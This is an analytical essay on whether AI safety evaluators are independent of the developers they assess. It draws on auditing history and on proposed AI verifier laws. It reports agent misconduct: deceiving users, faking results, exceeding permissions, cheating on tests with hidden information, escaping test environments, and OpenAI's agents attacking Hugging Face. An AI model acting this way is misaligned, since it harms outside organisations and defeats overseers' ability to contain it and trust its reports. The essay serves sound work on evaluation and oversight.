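Redwood Research, a nonprofit, is by its own account the least dependent of the five. A reader of Buck Shlegeris's post compared AI evaluators' position to Andersen's with Enron. Shlegeris agreed that the tension was concerning but replied that Redwood was mostly not in that position. He wrote that it would be a "bummer" if developers refused to work with Redwood officially, but that this wouldn't threaten its existence.

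| Evaluator | Who pays | What a developer could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, plus a small contract with the European AI Office | Free tokens, unreleased models, internal records, interviews |
| Apollo Research | Generally the party that commissions the work | Fees, unreleased models, internal records |
| Irregular | Customers and investors | Fees, unreleased models |
| UK AI Security Institute | The UK government | Unreleased models |
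| Redwood Research | Donors | Internal records |

### Whether developers should pay

Apollo wants evaluation to grow into an industry modelled on larger, established ones, and argues that evaluators should be fairly paid. It presents payment by the commissioning party as the best arrangement until other mechanisms become practical. One argument for this is that donors have limited money and may not want to subsidise checks on some of the world's most valuable companies forever.

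Apollo refuses pay that depends on its results, which removes one of the worst features of credit ratings. In the earlier example based on Mathis and colleagues' model, a rating agency gave bad products high ratings because the fee of 10 outweighed an expected loss of 6. If the issuer instead paid 5 whatever the agency concluded, a false rating would earn the agency nothing extra at the time. The agency would lie only if being honest would lose it more than 6 in later business, which is 30% of its future income.

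Evaluators still depend on developers for their next contract. An evaluator with four equal developer clients gets 25% of its income from each, and hiring more staff to do more work for all four would not change that percentage. An audit firm can reduce each client's influence by taking on more clients, but few developers build frontier models, so an evaluator would soon have to find other kinds of customers.

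METR gives accuracy as one reason for refusing payment. It also considers independent funding crucial for pursuing the most promising research and setting standards of evidence. Clients usually buy the tests they want, so a paid evaluator could report honestly on everything it examined and still never examine what the developer would prefer to keep untested.

METR competes with developers for researchers, but because it refuses their money, it can match their salaries only as far as donations allow. Money is no longer its only difficulty, however. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising.

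### One developer's share of METR's access

METR has acknowledged that needing good relations with developers made it slower to contest redactions in its Frontier Risk Report, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims. Auditors who worry about losing a client face the same pressure, though METR had no fees at stake.

METR's own records give a rough measure of how much it could lose. METR lists 22 risk assessments from March 2023 to September 2026. It did three without any company's involvement, all on Chinese models that anyone could download. The other 19 were partnerships with developers, and every one involved OpenAI, Anthropic or both. If each joint project is divided equally among the companies that took part, OpenAI accounts for 54% of the partnerships and Anthropic for 43%.

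The condition *s* ≤ *q* implies that an evaluator that cared only about continuing this work would refuse to give OpenAI a false opinion only if the chance of exposure were at least 54%. METR also does research on public models, which no developer can easily stop. If that research makes up half of what METR values, the threshold falls to 27%. That is still very high by the standards of auditing. Arthur Andersen got 0.6% of its revenue from Enron, which would put its threshold at 0.6% under the same condition.

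The count gives a short review the same weight as a long investigation, and it doesn't measure METR's character. But it shows that refusing money has not given METR a wide range of clients.

One security measure that developers have discussed could make the concentration worse. According to The Indian Express, companies worried about leaks have considered barring evaluators who work inside one developer from working at another at the same time. If the ban covered only individuals, an evaluation organisation could assign different people to each developer. If it covered the whole organisation, its client share would be 100%, and refusal would not be worthwhile unless exposure were certain.

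A developer's threat to withdraw access is also weaker the more it needs the evaluator. A commenter on METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report thought the evaluator needed the relationship more than the company did. That was probably true in May. By autumn, both Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly promised outside evaluation, and few organisations had the skill or reputation to provide it. A developer that dropped METR then would have had to explain why. On October 14, METR called for private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions. Anthropic announced its new terms the next day, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026).

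### Failures, records and expiring opinions

Like other issuers, an AI developer can keep a failure secret. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* mentions a case in which OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki and other websites. OpenAI chose not to disclose the incident until Reuters did.

An evaluator with good access may hear about failures that the public does not. METR's Frontier Risk Report drew partly on incidents that companies had disclosed privately to METR. Private disclosure makes METR better informed, but it does little to expose METR's own mistakes if the developer controls whether the evidence becomes public.

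METR's record is also short. It began in 2022 as a project of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, which announced in September 2023 that METR would become independent. Even if all 22 assessments on METR's list had been approvals and none had failed, a reader who started with even odds that METR was careful would have moved only to 1.6 to 1. This uses the earlier failure rates of 1% for a careful certifier and 3% for a lax one. Many of the assessments were measurements rather than approvals, so the record of tested approvals is even shorter.

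The work behind these attestations also varies widely. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took about 11 weeks and included interviews with staff. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Both appeared under METR's name within three weeks of each other, so a reader who trusts the name may give the lighter review more weight than Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes intended.

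AI models change so quickly that an evaluator's opinion of them can be out of date before anyone has tested it. The Frontier Risk Report covered a period that ended on March 16, and METR published it 64 days later. METR's November review of Anthropic's risk report covered models as of July 15. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes two newer internal models that Anthropic had finished training by October. If one of these had caused harm in November, METR could have truthfully replied that its opinion was about different models.

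Rapid change gives evaluators more chances to build a record. METR designed the Frontier Risk Report to assess companies periodically, rather than assess a model once at its release. With a series of similar reports, readers could check whether what METR expected in one report happened before the next. But if each report used new methods on new models, the earlier reports would be weaker evidence of how reliable the latest one is.

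### Staff and the people they answer to

Evaluators and developers draw on much the same pool of people. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR, and the researchers METR wants to hire could often work for a developer instead. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator's employee earns 200 a year and has a one-in-five chance of a developer's job that pays 600. That employee has an expected gain of 80 a year to protect, and this interest would not appear in the evaluator's accounts.

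The prospect of a job with a developer may encourage evaluators to test carefully but discourage them from writing bluntly about what they find. A developer may prefer to hire the person who found a flaw that everyone else missed, particularly if the flaw never became public. It has less reason to hire someone whose published conclusion embarrassed it.

Developers sometimes want strict testing because it benefits them. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user, and CAISI found two serious weaknesses that an attacker could have exploited. OpenAI could then repair them before criminals found them. Evaluators face a sharper conflict of interest when they have to tell the public that a model is too dangerous, or that the developer's argument is poor, than when they privately report a fixable fault.

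METR's donors want accurate warnings and gain nothing from false reassurance, unlike an issuer, which may be content with a lax certifier. If a scandal showed that METR had protected a developer, donors could stop paying without waiting for developers to object. Refusing developers' money doesn't make METR less dependent on them for access, but it leaves its funding in the hands of people who would want to withdraw it over a false opinion.

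Donors who worry about AI may, however, reward alarming results, which would bias METR in the opposite direction. This possibility deserves as much attention as the bias toward developers. METR has published some results that don't fit this bias. In 2025 it found that AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, which does not support alarm about rapid progress. When it later surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR warned that there were reasons to doubt the size of the effect.

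Other researchers also provide some counterweight to developers. According to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian report based on Reuters, more than 200 scientists and researchers signed an open letter asking for fully independent evaluation, broad access to models, and protection for evaluators from retaliation by developers. Their support would help an evaluator that lost access for being too critical, but they could not restore the access. Governments could perhaps do more, although a government may also want the developer to invest in its country.

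### Criticism that METR has published

However much METR depends on developers, it publishes conclusions they are unlikely to welcome. In May, it rejected Anthropic's evidence on automated research. According to Business Standard, it also found that an unreleased OpenAI model had repeatedly cheated on difficult tests by using hidden information.

The most awkward conclusion came in November, when METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published this disagreement shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public.

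METR's companion finding, that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, is weaker evidence of independence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace while METR was doing the work. The finding supported his argument, and an investor might have read it as good news. But METR's team does not seem to have been looking for this result. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the team had not expected substantial acceleration.

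These cases make it hard to believe that METR gives developers whatever opinion they want. They are weaker evidence of what METR would do if its conclusion could stop a release, because it agreed in each of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that the current risk of catastrophe was low.

### The May warning and the July attack

The Frontier Risk Report is the best test of METR so far, because a serious failure followed within two months. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside the four companies plausibly had the ability and the motive in February and March to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made stopping it a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially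 more plausible in the following months.

METR based its view of the agents' motives partly on 44 incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes these as agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, for example by leaving a closed test environment or faking results. METR found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish hard tasks or appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

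In July, OpenAI's agents left the closed environment of a security evaluation and attacked Hugging Face over several days. METR later investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. According to OpenAI, the attack ended on July 13, and the company did not discover until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

The attack fits most of what METR had written. The agents acted together without permission, and METR concluded that they seemed to want mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them. That is much closer to the earlier incidents than to a bid for lasting power. The agents went unnoticed for a week, but OpenAI moved to contain them once it knew. Their number is harder to reconcile with a "minimal" deployment, but METR had been describing the agents of February and March and had said it expected the danger to grow.

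It is also debatable whether the attack was a rogue deployment. OpenAI had deliberately started the agents for a test, but it had not authorised their attack. A strict reader could conclude that METR had warned of something slightly different.

METR's upper limit is the most useful part of the opinion because events could have contradicted it. If a large group of rogue agents had been operating soon after the report, and OpenAI had searched hard but failed to find or stop them, METR would have been wrong. Almost nothing could have contradicted the statement that agents "plausibly" could start a small deployment.

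Readers can learn more about an evaluator from one warning that comes true than from a long run of uneventful approvals. Suppose that, before an attack like this one, a careful evaluator would have given such a warning 80% of the time and a careless one 40% of the time. The warning then doubles the odds that the evaluator is careful. If 1% of a careful evaluator's approvals fail and 3% of a careless one's do, it would take 34 clean approvals to double those odds. But a warning is evidence of care only if careless evaluators warn less often, and an evaluator that called every danger plausible would have looked just as good in July.

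METR left comparisons between the four companies out of the report for the sake of access. This weakened the report in practice, because readers could not tell whether OpenAI's safeguards were better or worse than the others', and a warning shared among four developers puts little pressure on any of them. Shlegeris sees a trade-off between pressure and access. Comparable results push companies to behave better, but they also give a developer more to lose by showing an evaluator its secrets.

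He describes a similar choice for evaluators when a developer refuses access. If the evaluator gives its best guess, a developer with something to hide does better by staying silent. If it assumes the worst, the developer can call the assessment uninformed. AI Lab Watch once gave Google a poor mark for security because Google had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff thought this made the ratings less credible.

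### Irregular's misconfigured tests

The failure involving Irregular was one of competence. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 past test sessions and found three in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations. It later found a fourth in sessions it had missed. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that all four occurred in cybersecurity tests built by Irregular. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did. Lupa.cz's *I Anthropicu omylem "utekly" AI modely na internet a hackly několik firem* reports that Anthropic attributed this to a configuration error on Irregular's servers.

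This case shows that a certifier's mistake can easily stay hidden even when the evidence exists. The first search found one incident in every 47,000 sessions. The fourth incident happened in January, and Anthropic disclosed it in September. Anthropic had the records all along, but it looked for such incidents only after another developer's agents had caused a public scandal.

The division of blame comes from Anthropic, which is Irregular's client and has an interest in how blame is assigned. Anthropic had also been running its models in these environments for months without noticing that some were connected to the internet. A configuration error explains how the models reached the internet but not why they then attacked real organisations, and Anthropic itself criticised the models' reasoning.

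Outsiders would struggle to find out whether Irregular lost work because of the errors, since neither a developer nor its supplier has to announce the end of a contract. The organisations that suffered most had never chosen Irregular, so only developers could punish it by withdrawing business. Developers might reasonably keep a supplier that had corrected its mistake, especially if few others could build such tests.

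### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, concealed who was paying for its FrontierMath benchmark. It introduced the benchmark, a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024 and kept nearly all of the problems private so that developers could not train models on the answers. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Some of the mathematicians who had written the problems had not known about that support.

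Tamay Besiroglu, a founder of Epoch, said in January 2025 that its contract with OpenAI prevented it from disclosing their partnership until around the launch of o3. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors about the partnership. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train models on them.

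No evidence emerged that OpenAI had broken this agreement or that Epoch had favoured it. But readers had judged the test without knowing that one of the competitors had paid for it and could see the answers. Readers can't estimate an evaluator's client share if the contract hides the client. Secrecy about the funding is also much harder to justify than secrecy about the problems, because naming the funder would not have helped anyone cheat.

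Epoch later published that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to a separate 50 to check whether a model did worse on them. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and reported a score of about 10%, which showed that Epoch would publish a result less flattering than its funder's. The lower score did not prove OpenAI's false because, as Epoch pointed out, the released model, the amount of computing and the selection of problems all differed from those in OpenAI's test.

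### Who chooses the embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei promised to let embedded evaluators into Anthropic. These are outsiders who work inside the company with access to its internal systems. OpenAI made a similar promise. Each developer chooses its own evaluators, and The Indian Express reports that experts consider this a threat to the evaluators' independence.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic admitted the comparison was imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

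Anthropic's rules require evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of it. METR easily meets the financial requirement, because its donors pay for the six employees it has placed at Anthropic. Operational independence is harder when those employees use Anthropic's offices, computers and internal tools. Some operational dependence is probably unavoidable in any close inspection, but it gives Anthropic many small ways to make the work easier or harder.

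The six also work apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the same information. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it leaves fewer colleagues to catch an error or object to a compromise. If each of the six had a 2% chance of ever revealing that an opinion was false, the chance that at least one would is only 11%. Some Anthropic staff would also know the truth, which could raise the chance of someone revealing it.

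The first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. If Anthropic pays Faculty for the work, this is an ordinary issuer-pays arrangement. Accenture has a further interest because it and Anthropic announced a commercial partnership in December 2025 to help large companies adopt Claude. Andersen's consulting for Enron raised the same worry. Accenture is so large that Anthropic must supply only a small part of its revenue, but, as in Andersen's case, the relevant figure may be Anthropic's share of the revenue of the unit doing the work.

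OpenAI's four evaluators include METR, which does not charge, and Apollo, which generally does. If both publish assessments of the same company, readers may be able to compare a paid evaluator with an unpaid one, though differences in access and method would complicate the comparison.

In September, Anthropic engaged METR to investigate the four incidents in Irregular's tests. METR was to have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who could share confidential information. The initial agreement was for eight weeks, with an option to extend it. On November 16, almost ten weeks after the announcement, METR's front page featured its work on the Hugging Face attack and on research speed at Anthropic, but no report on these incidents. Such a short delay is no reason for suspicion. When METR does report, it may have to judge how much of the blame belongs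 to Anthropic, which gives it access, and how much to Irregular, a fellow evaluator.

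## Other ways of selecting, paying and checking certifiers

The clearest test of a different arrangement involved environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of the factories and changed who selected, paid and checked their auditors. The other factories went on choosing and paying their own.

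### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, a court order had required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, a team could audit no more than 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off an auditor that filed an inaccurate report.

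Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. At the prices factories paid, many auditors could hardly have taken all the measurements they reported.

The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each treated factory and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, arriving unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000,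 which kept the average at 45,000.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys. In 73% of cases, the reported figure was between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the colleges measured the dust at these factories, 59% were over the limit and only 19% were in that range. Auditors had apparently invented readings just below the limit, which were less likely to attract attention than very low ones.

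Auditors hired by the factories falsely reported 29% of readings across all pollutants as within the limit. The treatment reduced these false reports by about 80% but did not eliminate them, since 39% of the dust readings for treated factories were still in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

True pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations at the treated factories, according to a separate survey about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was at the dirtiest factories, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the utilities of about one in ten of the factories. More honest reports would probably have achieved less if nobody had been ready to act on them.

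In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked for treated and untreated factories at the same time. These firms reported more pollution at factories the researchers had assigned to them than at factories that had hired them, so the difference between the groups was not simply due to better auditors. Duflo and colleagues point out that a reputation for leniency is valuable to an auditor that needs factories to hire it.

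Because every treated factory got the whole package, the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes support one another. Without repeat readings, a factory could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a better report. If factories still chose their auditors, lenient ones would get more work. An assigned auditor could not afford to take the measurements if the fee did not cover their cost. They also found some evidence, though not from randomization, that the accuracy bonus improved reports in the second year.

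Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain why the auditors became more honest. Doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the treatment raised its average fee by only 21,000. Klein and Leffler's theory requires honest work to earn a premium, but these auditors earned little or none.

The trial also had the advantage that a second team could measure the same chimney with the same equipment ten days later and get roughly the right answer. Few other certifiers' work can be checked this way. No such measurement exists for whether a mortgage security deserves an AAA rating or whether an AI model might cause a catastrophe.

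### Taking the choice away from the issuer

Assignment changes the client share, *s*. If a client cannot dismiss its certifier, the certifier loses nothing by refusing to give a false opinion, so even a small exposure probability, *q*, keeps it honest. The client can still offer a bribe, but at a 10% chance of exposure, the certifier will refuse if its future income is worth at least ten times the bribe.

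Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, in whose model rating agencies inflate ratings once they have built up trust, proposed a similar remedy called "platform-pays". An issuer would pay its fee to a central platform, such as an exchange, which would choose and pay the rating agency, so the issuer and the agency would have no commercial dealings with each other. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate new structured products. The final Dodd-Frank Act instead required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC has not adopted it.

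A certifier that gets all its work from a platform depends entirely on whoever runs the platform. This is safe only if the operator wants accurate opinions. An exchange that earns money whenever a new security is listed might prefer agencies that rarely object, and a government might be lenient with an industry it wants to attract.

Random assignment also means that certifiers can't win more jobs by doing better work. Suppose every job pays 120, a careful examination costs 100 and a careless one costs 40. With the same number of jobs, the careless certifier makes 80 on each and the careful one makes 20. In Gujarat, the repeat readings and the accuracy bonus counteracted this incentive to be careless. A platform for credit ratings would have to wait for defaults to identify which agencies deserved more work.

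Milder reforms still let the issuer choose the agency. In 2008 the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge upfront for their ratings. An agency that has already been paid has less to gain from pleasing the issuer on that deal, but the issuer can still take its next deal elsewhere.

Mandatory rotation forces a company to change auditors after a fixed number of years, which limits how much future business the company can threaten to withdraw. A company with one year left can withhold only one year's fees. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of rotation before Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but the Act did not require it. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, and its auditors still gave false reports. An auditor that expects to lose a factory after three years may care even more about what other factories think of it.

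Sarbanes-Oxley and the SEC's 2003 rules also restricted the other services an auditor could sell to its audit clients. Such limits reduce the client's share of the auditor's income but do not affect the audit fee itself. Strausz's model predicts that they also have opposing effects on bribes and honest profits.

### Inspecting the certifier

Sarbanes-Oxley made auditors of public companies answerable to a nonprofit board, the PCAOB, which decides who may audit, investigates misconduct and sets fines. The board also inspects audit files to check whether the work supports the opinion. Inspection raises *q* because it can find bad work before a company fails. In Gujarat, if an auditor falsified ten readings, there was an 89% chance that the colleges would repeat at least one of them.

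Random checks work only if the certifier cannot predict them. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million after former senior staff learned from leaked information which audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and revised those files beforehand. An inspector may also find a complete, orderly file for an audit in which the auditors asked the wrong questions.

The PCAOB publishes the faults its inspectors find in individual audits, but keeps their criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. This gives firms a reason to improve quickly, but it also deprives companies of information that might help them choose an auditor.

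American oversight of rating agencies discloses even less about which agency was at fault. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the SEC examines every recognised agency each year and publishes a summary, but critics complain that these summaries generally do not name the agency responsible for a failing. Suppose an agency would lose 15% of its business if it were named. If readers know only that the offender is one of the three large agencies, and distrust all three equally, each loses 5%, so the two innocent agencies bear two-thirds of the penalty. Since many issuers need a rating from one of the three, the actual loss could be close to zero.

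The SEC may get more candid answers by keeping rating agencies' names out of its summaries, and naming an agency over a minor lapse could harm it unfairly. The EU's markets regulator names offenders. In 2021 it fined Moody's €3.7 million for breaking rules on conflicts of interest. The fine was small for a firm of Moody's size, but investors learned which agency had broken the rules.

A second certifier with full access to the evidence can catch errors that an inspector of files would miss, provided it does not depend on the same clients. Gujarat's engineering colleges met this requirement because their licences covered a different class of factory, so they had nothing to gain from being lenient or from making the auditors look bad. Where few organisations have the skills, as with frontier AI, the second certifier will probably depend on the same clients as the first.

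### Liability for wrong opinions

Liability increases what a certifier loses when a bad attestation is exposed, but only up to what it can pay. Suppose an evaluator has assets of $20 million, and a careless opinion creates a 1% chance of a catastrophe that does $5 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million, but the evaluator's expected payment is at most $200,000. The threat of bankruptcy may frighten its managers, but a catastrophe a hundred times smaller would also bankrupt the evaluator, so the threat is no greater for the larger one.

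Certifiers can also refuse to work if they face greater liability. The Dodd-Frank Act exposed rating agencies to the same liability as other experts when an issuer quoted their ratings in the prospectus for a new security. In July 2010 the agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings. SEC rules required ratings in prospectuses for asset-backed securities, so sales of new ones stalled until the SEC waived the requirement. The agencies were able to defeat the reform because the market could not function without them.

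Open-ended liability also discourages certifiers such as AI evaluators from entering the market, according to Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* reports that nobody has settled whether the evaluator, the developer or the user is liable when an AI system passes an evaluation and later causes harm. Shea Brown, who runs the AI auditing firm BABL AI, told Fathom that auditors need insurance designed for their profession.

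### Safeguards in "Frontier AI Auditing"

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) combine several of these remedies in a plan for AI. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to work under standard terms that prevent developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. Anyone moving between a developer and an auditor would face a cooling-off period. An "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB could withdraw accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. Philanthropists, investors, insurers and AI companies would pay for separate studies of how good the audits are.

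They call for urgent work on alternative ways of paying auditors that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but their main recommendations do not choose one.

They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much the auditor takes on trust from the developer. Level 1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the developer and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the developer's statements and assesses the developer as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer.

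Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They also want each conclusion to include the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when these no longer hold. This would help with a problem METR's reports have had, which is that a developer may be using newer models by the time an opinion appears.

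The levels would let readers tell a brief review from a thorough one even when both carry the same evaluator's name. But they measure how well the auditor can detect a dishonest developer, so readers would still have to judge whether the auditor itself was honest. A captured auditor with complete access could give a false opinion at level 4.

Some of the plan's dozens of contributors could gain from it. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up. According to Fortune (2026), Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company also fund AVERI, the nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded to promote such audits. This does not make the safeguards less sensible, and the contributors understand the work better than most outsiders.

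### Laws and bills on AI verifiers

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on July 23. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in committee. The bill would create two kinds of outside check.

Developers with revenue above $50 million that spend at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. The developer would choose and pay the auditor. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the payment could not depend on the result.

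Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), an AI evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate and report at least every six months. It would have to send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not block an adverse one.

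The developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report and to explain any redactions. Officials could read the unredacted report and challenge redactions they thought too broad. The verifier would have to describe any significant limits on its access. These provisions would give readers firmer guarantees than METR has obtained through private agreements.

The Commerce Department could check a verifier by ordering another assessment to see whether its findings could be reproduced. It would also have to revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. Losing the licence would be a serious loss for a verifier that expected more clients.

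Other parts of the bill weaken that threat. Safeguards count as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and hardly any event short of a disaster could prove such a judgement wrong. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for deaths and serious injuries that result from wilful misconduct. This might persuade more organisations to apply for licences, but it leaves loss of the licence as the main penalty for a false opinion.

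The developer would still choose its verifier, and the bill does not limit how often it could switch. Suppose six developers are large enough to need a verifier, and three verifiers share them equally. Each developer then supplies half of its verifier's income from this work. A verifier that cared only about that income would refuse to give a false opinion only if the chance of losing its licence was at least 50%. The department could reduce this pressure through its rules on conflicts of interest, which it would have 180 days to write.

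California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, does not require AI developers to hire a verifier. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows the state's standards would be relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls SB 813 a failed bill, but it describes a very different earlier version, which would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body.

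By 2028 a state agency must set the requirements for becoming a verifier and the procedures for suspending one. The party being assessed may pay the verifier at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The verifier must also be operationally independent of that party, which could be awkward for evaluators who work inside a developer's offices. The law requires verifiers to report every year on their methods and any relevant changes in funding, but it does not require anyone to publish the audits.

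Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. According to CIO Dive, the bill creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. A registry makes auditors easier to find and could make bad ones easier to exclude, but by itself it does not change who hires them.

Connecticut has authorised a pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the pilot as voluntary, with the state setting the safety outcomes and the verifiers checking whether products achieve them. According to AI Frontiers, certification would help a company defend itself in court but would not protect it completely.

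| Arrangement | Who selects the verifier | Who pays | Who oversees the verifier | What readers can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | The developer | The developer | No licensing body | A summary and a redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | The developer, from those with a licence | The developer, on terms the bill leaves open | The US Commerce Department | A summary and a redacted report |
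| Connecticut pilot | The company that wants certification | Typically that company | The state's consumer-protection department | The certification |
| California's SB 813 | Whoever wants an assessment | Often the assessed party | The state's Government Operations Agency | No audit that the law requires anyone to publish |

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in this area. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as Illinois's SB 315, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece from Fathom in the Washington Examiner, says the three laws require developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, and argues that this leaves developers "grading their own homework".

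### Should developers hire their own verifiers?

An essay in AI Frontiers objects that such arrangements are largely a new version of issuer-pays, because developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. The essay acknowledges the case for private verifiers, which are closer to the technology than any government agency and can change their methods faster than a legislature can change a law. Supporters also expect competition to discipline verifiers.

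Gujarat gives reason to doubt that last hope. Its auditors competed hard, but on price and leniency, because many factories wanted a cheap report with results within the limits.

Supporters of licensed verifiers often compare them to other professions. One supporter notes in a Fortune opinion piece (2026) that public companies do not decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. The companies do, however, hire the auditors who decide, as Enron hired Andersen.

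Fathom had expressed some of the same concern before AI Frontiers' essay appeared. It criticised an OpenAI proposal under which developers would hire their own auditors, and preferred government-licensed verifiers, with rules to protect their financial independence. It also wants verifiers to test models directly instead of confirming that developers have followed their own procedures. Fathom thinks verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for lesser harms, and concedes that a competitive market suits the voluntary part better.

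However, Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act, under which developers also hire their own verifiers. The main difference from the OpenAI proposal is that verifiers need a licence, so the government can remove a bad one. A developer can still replace a strict verifier with another licensed one.

Patrick Sullivan, of the compliance firm A-LIGN, told Fathom that people will always doubt the impartiality of a "pay-for-play business". His solution is to have accreditors supervise the firms that do the assessments. Accounting relies on much the same kind of supervision, which works best when the accreditor repeats some of the work.

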